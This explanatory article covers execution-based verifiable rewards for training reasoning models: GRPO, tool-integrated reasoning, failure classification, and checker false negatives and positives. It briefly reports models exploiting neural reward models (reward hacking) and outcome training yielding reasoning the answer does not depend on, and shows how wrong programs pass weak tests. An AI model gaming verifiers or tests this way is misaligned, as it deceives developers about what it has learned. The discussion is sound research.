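# Running code as a reward signal for reasoning models, and how tool errors distort what they learn

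## How running code produces a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program scores each attempt, and the training step makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train a family of open models. The standard method at the time scored a model's text with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a fixed checking function that gives a set reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise.

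A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any code the model runs and the output it gets back. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the result is correct, and how it does this depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built training tasks in six domains and scored all of them 0 or 1. For mathematics, their verifier extracts the final answer from an agreed place in the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored reference answer. For programming, it runs the submitted code against a suite of tests and gives 1 only if every test passes, so a program that fails one test in fifty gets the same 0 as a program that never starts. Science answers are too open-ended for fixed rules, so a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters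 judges whether the answer agrees with the reference. These are all outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result and not on the steps that led to it.

### From eight scores to an update

A score of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves and a great deal on one that it almost never solves. The most common algorithm in this field, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), handles this by comparing rollouts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, at that time with a learned reward model doing the scoring. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and computes an advantage for each:

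A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

If four rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the group's rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5, and since every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

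The values move with the difficulty of the task. If only one rollout of the eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. With seven correct it is the other way round: the successes earn +0.38 each and the single failure takes −2.65. So the penalty for failing is heaviest on tasks that the model can otherwise solve, which is awkward if the failure was not the model's fault. When all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. (Some developers score −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer. Under this formula that changes nothing, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch of the scale.)

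Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplified, needs an additional neural network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect from a half-finished text. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and accurate estimates are hard to make when the text is long. DeepSeek-AI (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek-R1* that a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first, so a partial rollout is a poor predictor of the final score. GRPO needs only the group's average reward instead, but it requires more samples. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 rollouts for each question and used 32 questions in each training step.

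The advantage then has to reach the text itself. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Leaving out refinements, the model's weights move in the direction

sum over tokens of A × (gradient of the log-probability of that token)

so each token in a +1 rollout becomes more likely in its context and each token in a −1 rollout less likely. One of the refinements is a cap on the size of the step: once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

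This method gives every step in a rollout the same score, whether or not the step is correct. If a rollout contains forty sound deductions and a mistake in the last line, all forty deductions get −1. The method still works because sound deductions appear more often in rollouts that succeed than in rollouts that fail, and the difference accumulates over thousands of groups. But it depends on failure being reasonably good evidence of bad reasoning.

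### Execution as judge and execution as tool

Code can be run at two points in this process. One is after the model submits a finished program, when the verifier runs it against tests to set the reward. The original DeepSeek-R1 was trained this way on about 17,000 competition-style algorithm problems, with hidden tests for both correctness and speed. The model had no tools, so code ran only after it had finished writing. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the lack of tools among the model's limitations.

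Computing the reward also requires tests. For more than 7,600 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek-AI had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. The team discarded tests that gave wrong outputs on known correct submissions, then kept the remaining tests that caught known incorrect ones. How well the final tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones is therefore limited by the submissions used to select them.

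In the other arrangement, called tool-integrated reasoning, the model uses code execution as a tool. It writes code in the middle of its reasoning, has it run, reads the output and continues. The code is intermediate work, and a separate check scores the final answer. In mathematics, that check usually compares the answer with a reference value and does not evaluate the code.

If the judge's run crashes, the rollout is already over and the reward is 0, but if a tool call crashes, the model gets an error message and can try again, so the reward may still be 1. Some systems run code in both roles. *RLEF* (2024), a method for training code-writing models on execution feedback, runs a small set of public tests after each attempt and shows the model what failed. The model can then revise its program, several times if necessary, before a fuller set of private tests determines the reward.

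### One rollout with a code interpreter

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example from a model with 7 billion parameters. The task is to maximise the real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z over all complex numbers z with absolute value 4.

The model begins in prose by writing z as 4e^(iθ), expanding the expression, and getting a real part of 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ. It states that an expression of the form a cos θ + b sin θ has a maximum of √(a² + b²), then writes a block of Python that computes √(324² + 432²) and prints the result. Generation pauses while the training system extracts the code and sends it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The sandbox returns "540". The system inserts that output into the text, and the model resumes and gives 540 as its final answer. The verifier checks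 that this matches the reference answer and sets the reward to 1.

If the code had lacked its print command, the sandbox would have returned nothing, even though the mathematics would have been just as correct. The model might then have tried again, worked out the square root by hand, or guessed.

Systems differ in how they decide when to pause the model and run its code. One common method waits for the model to write a special marker after its code, so even good code doesn't run if the model omits the marker. Bai and colleagues instead run the code as soon as a complete, well-formed block appears, which they found less noisy. Systems also differ in what they keep between calls. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps variables and imports, so the model can build on an earlier computation in a few lines. The paper's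 evaluation allows up to 128 calls per rollout, while Bai and colleagues trained with a limit that rose from two to four.

### Why the tool's output stays out of the loss

The finished rollout is a single string of text containing the model's reasoning and code along with the sandbox's output, "540". If the update treated all of this text alike, it would also change the probability of the sandbox's output, which has little to do with teaching the model to solve problems. A +1 rollout would make the model more likely to write "540" itself after that code, in effect training it to predict the interpreter's output without running anything. A −1 rollout would make the model less likely to write "540" there, even though the output was accurate.

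Developers therefore mask the tool's output by leaving its tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads these tokens, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them. Bai and colleagues say they do this because external feedback is variable and does not resemble the model's own writing, so learning to reproduce it destabilises training.

Text returned by tools can disrupt training even when it is masked. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found that it makes the model more likely to produce very improbable tokens afterwards, which makes optimisation harder. Training collapsed when they split each batch of rollouts into four successive updates, so that the later updates used rollouts from a slightly outdated model. Using each batch for a single update largely fixed the problem.

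Masking also doesn't apply to the code that the model wrote. *AgentMath* (2025), a tool-using system for mathematics, computes one GRPO advantage for the whole rollout, as is typical. A call that fails with a syntax error gets the same advantage as the reasoning around it, so the failed call also gets +1 when the rollout ends with a correct answer.

### From graded penalties to a bare outcome

The earliest of these systems used a more detailed reward than most current ones do. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a code model on the results of unit tests, which are small checks of a program's behaviour, and distinguished four results:

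| What happened to the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| It did not compile | −1.0 |
| It compiled but crashed when run | −0.6 |
| It ran but failed at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passed all tests | +1.0 |

They also trained a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes would occur, and used it to spread the reward over individual tokens. The benchmark result is now dated. The largest model had 770 million parameters and solved a little over 2 percent of the problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt, then a record. The reward scale is still instructive because it distinguishes kinds of failure but ranks them by how far the program got. A correct algorithm with a missing bracket therefore scores −1.0, which is worse than the −0.3 given to a hopeless algorithm with clean syntax.

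By 2024, binary rewards had replaced graded ones. *RLEF* gave a binary reward based on the private tests and relied on feedback between attempts to give the model more detailed information. It reported large gains on competition problems for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, though these results are now of historical interest.

*DeepSeek-R1* then showed, in January 2025, that a model could improve greatly at competition mathematics with a simple reward based on outcomes. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a base model with no fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. During training, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number.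 DeepSeek-AI had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, so for these tasks it used a rule-based verifier instead, which looked safer.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to call a Python sandbox while it reasoned. The model saw both results and error messages, but this tool output was masked from the training loss. Training used PPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Code earned no reward just for running, partly to limit reward hacking. After 400 training steps, the model reached 67.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 49.3 percent on AIME 2025. The same base model trained on text alone reached 40.0 and 36.7 percent, and needed more than 1,000 steps.

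Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that gap. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions containing code, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 40.9 percent, about the same as the final score from text-only training. Training with the outcome reward added the remaining 26 points. It also led the model to correct its own code, a skill the fine-tuning data had not explicitly taught. In one rollout, the model called a function that its code had not defined. After receiving the error message, it wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a version that ran.

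Scores have since risen considerably. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues report 96.7 percent on AIME 2025 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 99.2 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one, again rewarding only the outcome. They started from much stronger models, which already scored 82.5 and 88.8 percent without tools, and they too fine-tuned on worked examples first. Before this training, giving the 30-billion-parameter model access to Python lowered its accuracy on a harder set of problems from 66 to 58 percent, even though the model hardly ever used it.

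### What a zero can mean

The bare outcome reward has clearly worked, but it combines four things in one number: whether the reasoning was sound, whether the code expressed it, whether the sandbox ran the code properly, and whether the verifier judged the answer correctly. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes a related problem, which is that a program can pass its tests and still be insecure or unreadable. The problem here arises earlier, because a fault in the sandbox or the verifier can make even the correctness signal wrong.

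The four failures in the earlier group of eight could have had four different causes. In the first rollout, the model used a false identity (a reasoning error). In the second, it had the right method but never printed the result, so it guessed (a tool error). In the third, the sandbox server hung and the rollout ran out of time (an environment fault). In the fourth, the model answered 0.5 where the reference was 1/2, and the verifier did not recognise the two as equal (a verifier error). All four rollouts get an advantage of −1 on every token the model wrote, although only the first failed because of its reasoning.

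Whether a response's code ran does not determine whether its answer is correct. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses by their trained 7-billion-parameter model to 60 AIME problems. Of the 345 correct responses, 39.4 percent contained code that had failed to execute. Of the 615 incorrect ones, 36.0 percent contained only code that had run without errors. These proportions come from a single model, and a model that was better at programming would presumably fail less often. Most published training experiments use open models of roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, so there is much less evidence about larger models or long software projects.

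## Telling a reasoning error from a tool error

A training log shows where a rollout failed, which is often a poor guide to why. The four causes of a zero therefore need definitions that refer to the mistake itself:

- A reasoning error is a mistake in the method or inference that would remain if the code expressed it perfectly.
- A tool error is a mistake by the model in expressing or running its method, such as bad syntax, a malformed call or a missing print statement.
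- An environment fault is a failure of the sandbox or its servers that the model did not cause.
- A verifier error is a wrong verdict on a result that reached the verifier intact.

The model is responsible for both reasoning errors and tool errors, so a reward of zero for either is at least fair for the rollout as a whole. A zero caused by an environment fault is uninformative, and a zero caused by a verifier error is wrong because the rollout deserved credit.

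One rollout can contain several of these failures. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring how tool-using models perform, sorts failures under 17 labels and lets any number of them apply to the same attempt. There are labels for reasoning errors, failed tool calls, badly delivered answers and runtime disruptions. These categories differ slightly from the ones above. The label for failed tool calls covers malformed arguments but also time limits and incompatible environments, so it includes some environment faults.

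### From the model's text to the reward

A solution goes through five stages on its way to a reward, and most of them allow more than one cause of failure.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The system finds the code or the final answer in the text | The model omits a required marker (tool error); the verifier misses a correctly marked answer (verifier error) |
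| Parsing | The interpreter checks the code's grammar | A bracket or colon is missing (tool error) |
| Execution | The sandbox runs the code | An import is missing (tool error); the server crashes (environment fault); the method is far too slow (reasoning error) |
| Output | The system collects what the program printed | The program prints nothing (tool error); the sandbox loses the output (environment fault) |
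| Comparison | The verifier checks the result against the reference or the tests | The number is wrong (reasoning error or tool error); the verifier rejects an equivalent form (verifier error) |

A pure reasoning error usually causes no trouble before the comparison, because wrong mathematics can be perfectly good Python.

The rules for extracting a model's answer from its text can affect its score. When the model has not marked its answer, the normal extractor in *AlphaDiana* takes the last line of the text or the last whole number. Zhou and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs with a stricter extractor that accepted only boxed or explicitly marked answers. Most scores did not change, but on one set of olympiad problems, the score fell by 4 percentage points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model working through OpenCode, a program that gives models access to tools.

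### Malformed code that resembles wrong reasoning

Suppose the task is to read two whole numbers and print their greatest common divisor. This program is correct, and for 12 and 18 it prints 6:

```python
import math
a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(math.gcd(a, b))
```

Four small slips each reduce its reward to 0.

Models usually put a fence, a line of three backticks, above and below their code. If the model leaves out the closing fence, an extractor that looks for both finds no program. A program without the `import math` it needs still runs, but it stops with a NameError after reading its input.

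If the last line is `math.gcd(a, b)`, the program computes 6, discards it and ends normally without printing anything. An interactive notebook would display the value, so omitting `print` is harmless there. If the last line is `print("GCD:", math.gcd(a, b))`, the program prints "GCD: 6" instead of the expected "6" and fails a strict comparison.

A model makes a reasoning error, by contrast, if it always treats the smaller number as the greatest common divisor and writes `print(min(a, b))`. This program runs cleanly but prints 12, which is wrong. It is right whenever the smaller number divides the larger, as with 6 and 18, so it would pass some tests that all four slips fail. An all-or-nothing reward gives all five programs zero. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) criticizes execution rewards in general for this.

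The missing print and the extra label are both common in practice. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, ran three open models of about 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems, where a program must read its input and print its answer in an exact format. The best of the three passed all tests on only 14.3 percent of the problems. The failures divided roughly as follows:

| What happened | Share of failures |
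|---|---|
| Wrong output | 60% |
| No output | 25% |
| Timeout or hang | 8% |
| Crash | 5% |
| Memory error | 2% |

These shares probably describe only the programs that parsed, because the list has no class for invalid syntax, which affected about half of all programs when averaged over the three models. The classes also describe symptoms, so a single class can include failures with different causes. "Wrong output" covers programs that print an extra label and programs with a fundamentally wrong algorithm. "No output" covers programs with no print statement and programs whose faulty logic never reaches one. Sijwali and Saha describe many of these failures as near misses, which is plausible, but they did not repair the programs to check how many were. They used the classes to design a graded reward and tried it on 20 problems, where the best version passed at least one test on only one problem.

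How often tool errors occur also depends on the model and the task. *ToRA* (2023), which describes an early system that mixed written reasoning with code, reports a hand analysis of 100 randomly chosen solutions to competition mathematics problems. Incorrect reasoning accounted for 38 percent, while inappropriate tool use, syntax errors and runtime errors together accounted for 28 percent. Zhou and colleagues found a reasoning error in 83 percent of 2,857 wrong answers from three much newer models. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the newer labels overlap, a language model assigned them, and some attempts used no tools. Still, they fit the expectation that as models get better at programming, a larger share of their failures has other causes.

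### What one missing print does to a group

In the group of eight from the previous section, four rollouts were correct and four were not, so the advantages were +1 and −1. Let one of the correct rollouts lose its print statement. The rewards are now 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The advantages become

(1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29 for the three remaining successes

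(0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77 for the five zeros

The rollout with the missing print goes from +1 to −0.77, so the update now penalises its sound derivation along with the slip. The penalty for the four rollouts that were wrong shrinks from −1 to −0.77.

How much harm this does depends on the other rollouts. If all four correct rollouts used the same method, the method still gains overall, with a total advantage of about +3.1 (3 × 1.29 − 0.77) instead of +4. The update also discourages leaving out the print, which is useful. But if the penalised rollout was the only one to try a better method, that method is only penalised. On a hard task where the penalised rollout was the only correct one of the eight, its advantage falls from +2.65 to 0, because all eight rewards are now the same.

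### Repairing the code and nothing else

One test, based on the definition of a reasoning error, is to repair only the code, leave the reasoning unchanged, and run the program again. If the result is now correct, the rollout failed because of a tool error; otherwise, the reasoning was at fault. Adding a print to the silent program above produces 6, so that was a tool error. The `min` program has a reasoning error, because its code already implements the intended method and replacing `min` with `gcd` would change that method.

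Two checks take less work than repairing a failure and should come first. Rerunning the unchanged code in a fresh sandbox will expose many environment faults, and giving the original output to a more careful checker will expose many verifier errors. Only failures that remain after both checks are worth repairing.

The method must be written down outside the code, usually in the prose before it, so that the repairer doesn't have to guess what the code was meant to do. The tests must be good enough to establish whether the repaired code is correct. Most importantly, the repairer must not solve the problem. A strong language model asked to fix a bug may well replace the whole algorithm with a correct one, and then every reasoning error would look like a tool error. The permitted changes must therefore be limited to syntax, imports, names, input and output, and places where the code departs from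 the written plan.

The test also misses tool errors in rollouts that contain both kinds of error, because repairing the code still leaves the result wrong. Compute is another obstacle, since each failure needs an extra round of generation and execution, and a single training step can include hundreds of failures. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a proxy that takes less compute, the textual similarity between the failed code and the model's own corrected version.

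The closest experiment so far is in *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026). They collected 83 programming contest problems, each with complete official tests and an expert's editorial, a plain-language explanation of the algorithm and why it works. They then had 19 models write programs under three conditions: from the problem alone, from the model's own editorial, and from the expert's editorial.

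Average success was 23.2 percent with the problem alone, 23.1 percent with the model's own editorial, and 37.7 percent with the expert's editorial. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, scored 67.5, 68.7 and 83.1 percent respectively. Because the expert's plan is correct, Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the failures that remain with the expert's editorial to implementation.

They also had an experienced competitor judge the plans in 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, without knowing which model wrote each one. The competitor rated 15 plans correct and 7 incorrect. Of the programs written from correct plans, 12 passed, two timed out and one had a runtime error. None of the programs written from incorrect plans passed. So a correct plan was necessary for these problems, but a fifth of the correct plans failed because of the code. That fraction is only a rough estimate, since it comes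 from 15 plans and one judge.

Another experiment came even closer to the repair test by having one model write code from another model's plan. In some cases a weaker model turned a stronger model's plan into working programs more often than the stronger model did. If a new coder succeeds with an unchanged plan, the original failure looks like a tool error. This doesn't separate the two kinds of error perfectly, because plans leave gaps that the coder has to fill. When a language model judged plans on a larger scale, a few programs passed even though their plans had been rated wrong. Either the rating was wrong or the coder had improved on the plan.

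### What a traceback leaves out

When a Python program crashes, the interpreter prints a traceback showing the type of error and the line where the program stopped. This is not always enough to classify the failure without repairing the program. For example, an IndexError means that the program asked for an item beyond the end of a list. The model may have typed `i + 1` where its plan called for `i`, or it may have miscounted the items in its reasoning. Both mistakes produce the same traceback. There are also failures that produce no traceback, such as a missing print statement.

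Looking at the whole rollout helps less than one might expect. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models a calculator and school-level word problems padded with plausible but irrelevant sentences. They tested each problem under four conditions, each adding one element to the last: plain written reasoning, the prompt format used for tool calls, tool calls that returned nothing useful, and working tools. For each problem a model got wrong with working tools, they looked for the earliest condition in which it failed.

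Between 70 and 79 percent of those wrong answers were on problems that the same model had solved by plain reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 195 of the wrong answers appeared to be planning errors, in which the model had adequate evidence and working tools but made a coherent, wrong calculation. Yet it had solved about four-fifths of those problems without tools. Anyone reading the rollouts would have blamed the reasoning, but the procedure for calling tools seems to have disrupted it.

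That last step is an inference. The model reasoned afresh in each condition, so the experiment shows that it could solve the problem, but not whether its reasoning in a particular failed rollout was sound. The pattern also reversed on questions that required finding facts in a text, where 63 to 77 percent of the wrong answers were on questions the model also got wrong without tools. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer, and the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the word problems rose from 52 to 89 percent. This shows how much accuracy was lost between the problem and the tool's result, but the gain can't be attributed to fixing tool errors alone, because a tool that supplies the answer also corrects reasoning errors.

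People find the classification difficult too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two annotators independently applied the 17 labels to 42 failed attempts. They agreed on 86.8 percent of the yes-or-no decisions, but in most of those the label clearly did not apply. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.47.

Running a program can reliably show whether it parsed, crashed, ran out of time, printed nothing or printed the wrong thing, and a second run can show whether a fault was temporary. An execution trace gives much finer detail because it records every statement the program ran and the value of every variable. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses such traces to check a model's predictions about intermediate values and the next statement, which a reward for the final output leaves unchecked.

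A trace shows only what the program did. Judging whether a value is wrong also requires knowing what the method called for at that point, which only the model's prose can state. Passing the tests doesn't prove the program correct either. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, and the program may be wrong on the rest.

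### Cases on the border

A timeout has three possible causes, one of which is an algorithm too slow for the stated limit. That is a reasoning error, because even a perfect implementation of the algorithm would time out. For one contest problem, DeepSeek-R1 planned to compare shapes on a grid by scanning every cell for each placement, although the official solution needs only the cells on the boundary. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, that means checking a million cells per placement instead of a few thousand.

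Two of the seven plans that the competitor rejected had a sound idea that was too slow. The two timeouts among the accepted plans were tool errors, because those plans were fast enough in theory but the code was not. A timeout on an overloaded server is an environment fault, though its log entry may look identical.

Some developers use a rule of thumb to tell the two apart. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which describes the training of a model that judges code, gives zero reward to rollouts that exceed their token budget but drops those that exceed the time limit. This is reasonable because the number of tokens depends on the model, while elapsed time also depends on the servers. But a model can also escape the penalty when the delay comes from its own very slow code.

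An infinite loop can also come from either kind of error. A binary search, which repeatedly halves a range, needs to move its lower limit to `mid + 1`. If the code says `lo = mid`, the range can stop shrinking and the loop never ends. When the prose describes the search correctly, this is a tool error, and adding `+ 1` fixes it. But if the method is to repeat a calculation until the result settles, and the result never settles, the error is in the reasoning and repairing the code won't help.

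When code works but solves the wrong problem, the cause is normally a reasoning error. In another of the contest problems, DeepSeek-R1's plan required every point in a network to have as many connections leading in as leading out, a condition that was not in the task. Even a program that followed the plan perfectly would have ruled out valid solutions.

A program that runs but returns a wrong number is the hardest to classify from the outside. Suppose a model decides to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and writes `sum(range(1, 100))`. Python's `range` stops before its upper limit, so the result is 4950 instead of 5050. This is a tool error because the model reasoned correctly but wrote the wrong code. The program runs normally, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the code with the model's prose. If the prose had said "the numbers below 100", the same code would contain a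 reasoning error. Sometimes the tool itself is at fault. *Tools Fail* (2024), a study of errors that tools make without warning, traces failures to the tool's input, the tool or the surrounding context. This report classifies a bad input from the model as a tool error and a broken calculator as an environment fault.

A tool can also work as designed and still not help. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) gives the example of 9x³ − 20x = 8√2. The algebra package SymPy did not return an exact real solution, and the model got no further. The equation has simple exact solutions, though. Substituting x = a√2 gives 9a³ − 10a − 4 = 0, and a = −2/3 is a root. This was a tool error if the substitution counts as a better way of calling SymPy, and a reasoning error if it counts as a mathematical idea that the model lacked. The second reading seems more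 natural, but the repair test can't settle the question without a rule about which repairs are allowed.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

The four causes explain rewards of 0, but a reward of 1 can be just as ambiguous. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems that code helps with but cannot solve alone. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent, but the models also tended to replace proof with computation. For example, they would try many values and report the smallest result as the minimum, without showing that nothing smaller exists.

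Among correct answers, a language model acting as judge preferred the reasoning written without tools in 52.4 percent of comparisons, a small margin, and for two of the seven models it preferred the reasoning written with tools. Still, the code in such solutions runs properly and the final number is right, so a verifier that checks only the number accepts them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether training on outcomes at least makes the written reasoning matter. They used two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how far the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p(k) of the answer it eventually gave. With T tokens in the full reasoning,

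CIR = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If the model would have given the same answer with the same confidence from the start, CIR is 0.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could use the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if both attempts produce the same answer and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

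Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. On one task, which required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as training with reasoning. Where either measure was higher, training with reasoning beat it by roughly 18 percentage points.

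The decline was avoidable. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked explanations before reinforcement learning raised both measures on eight of the tasks where they had ended near zero. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both on those eight tasks.

These models were small and worked on short tasks with no code to run, so the figures may not carry over to a large model working through a long program. But they do show that the repair test assumes the model reached its answer by the method in its prose. Where CIR is near zero, the prose could contain a false step that didn't affect the result, or a sound derivation that the model never used.

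## When the checker gives the wrong verdict

A verifier makes a false negative error when it gives correct work no reward, and a false positive error when it rewards incorrect work. Neither is visible in a training log, because a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one. In many measurements, checkers that compare answers err by rejecting correct work, while test suites err by accepting incorrect work. This pattern is often stated as a general rule, but some important measurements don't fit it.

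Published error rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a model gives 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, and the verifier rejects all the wrong ones along with 98 of the correct ones. The false-negative rate is 98/700, or 14 percent, but 98 of the 398 rejections, or 25 percent, are mistaken. If the model improves to 900 correct answers out of 1,000 and the verifier still rejects 14 percent of them and all the wrong ones, 126 of the 226 rejections, or 56 percent, are mistaken. A rejection therefore becomes weaker evidence of a wrong answer as the model improves, even if the verifier stays the same.

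### Why equal answers fail to match

A mathematics checker has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. Comparing them character by character rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and (b + 2)(a + 5) when it is (a + 5)(b + 2). Converting both to decimals fixes the first case but requires a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as equal. Algebra software can expand both products and confirm that they are equal, but it has to parse them first, and models write the same formula in many notations.

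Whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. Equality can also be too weak a requirement. If the task is to factorise x² − 4, an answer of x² − 4 equals the reference (x − 2)(x + 2) but is wrong because it isn't factorised.

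Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often four common checker configurations reject answers equivalent to the reference. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. All rejections are therefore false negatives, and nobody has to judge them case by case. Two of the configurations come from math-verify, a Hugging Face library. The third is a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and the fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra software.

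Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, which gives the range of 53.8 to 95.2 percent. The published counts also allow a calculation over all 31,266 rewrites:

| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |
| math-verify, LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
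| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |

The string normaliser loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, forms that it never claimed to support.

Most of the rejections had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures of math-verify's default configuration, which reads answers in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for formulas. This configuration accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. The cascade judged every equivalent pair correctly when it returned a verdict, but on 12.7 percent of these pairs it hit a parsing error and returned none. A training system that scores such an error as zero turns it into a false negative.

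The cascade also produced false positives. Its tolerance is one part in 10,000, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the cascade accepted all of them if the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected all of them if it was smaller. It would therefore reward an off-by-one mistake on any counting problem whose answer is at least 10,000.

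Models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, so these percentages are not the error rates of a real training run. Huang and colleagues give a closer estimate, because they tested three rule-based checkers on answers that models wrote. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the true labels, and these agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000. For answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than 99 percent of what the checkers accepted was correct, but they accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers on average, and 78 percent on a difficult dataset. Hugging Face's checker missed more correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems those models can solve. On general science questions, it accepted only 47 percent of the correct answers.

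In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found that the models had misjudged only one. The abstract mistakenly presents the 38.5 percent as a share of all the model's responses, rather than of the rejected ones. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

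### How a wrong program passes its tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrong program by ChatGPT that passed all of its tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The program was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. It sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. The numbers in the tests, such as 2, 3 and 4, happen to come out in order anyway, but given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

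Liu and colleagues automatically generated more test inputs, raising the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, and one weaker model lost more than a fifth of its passes. Those models are outdated, but the original tests would still accept the same wrong programs.

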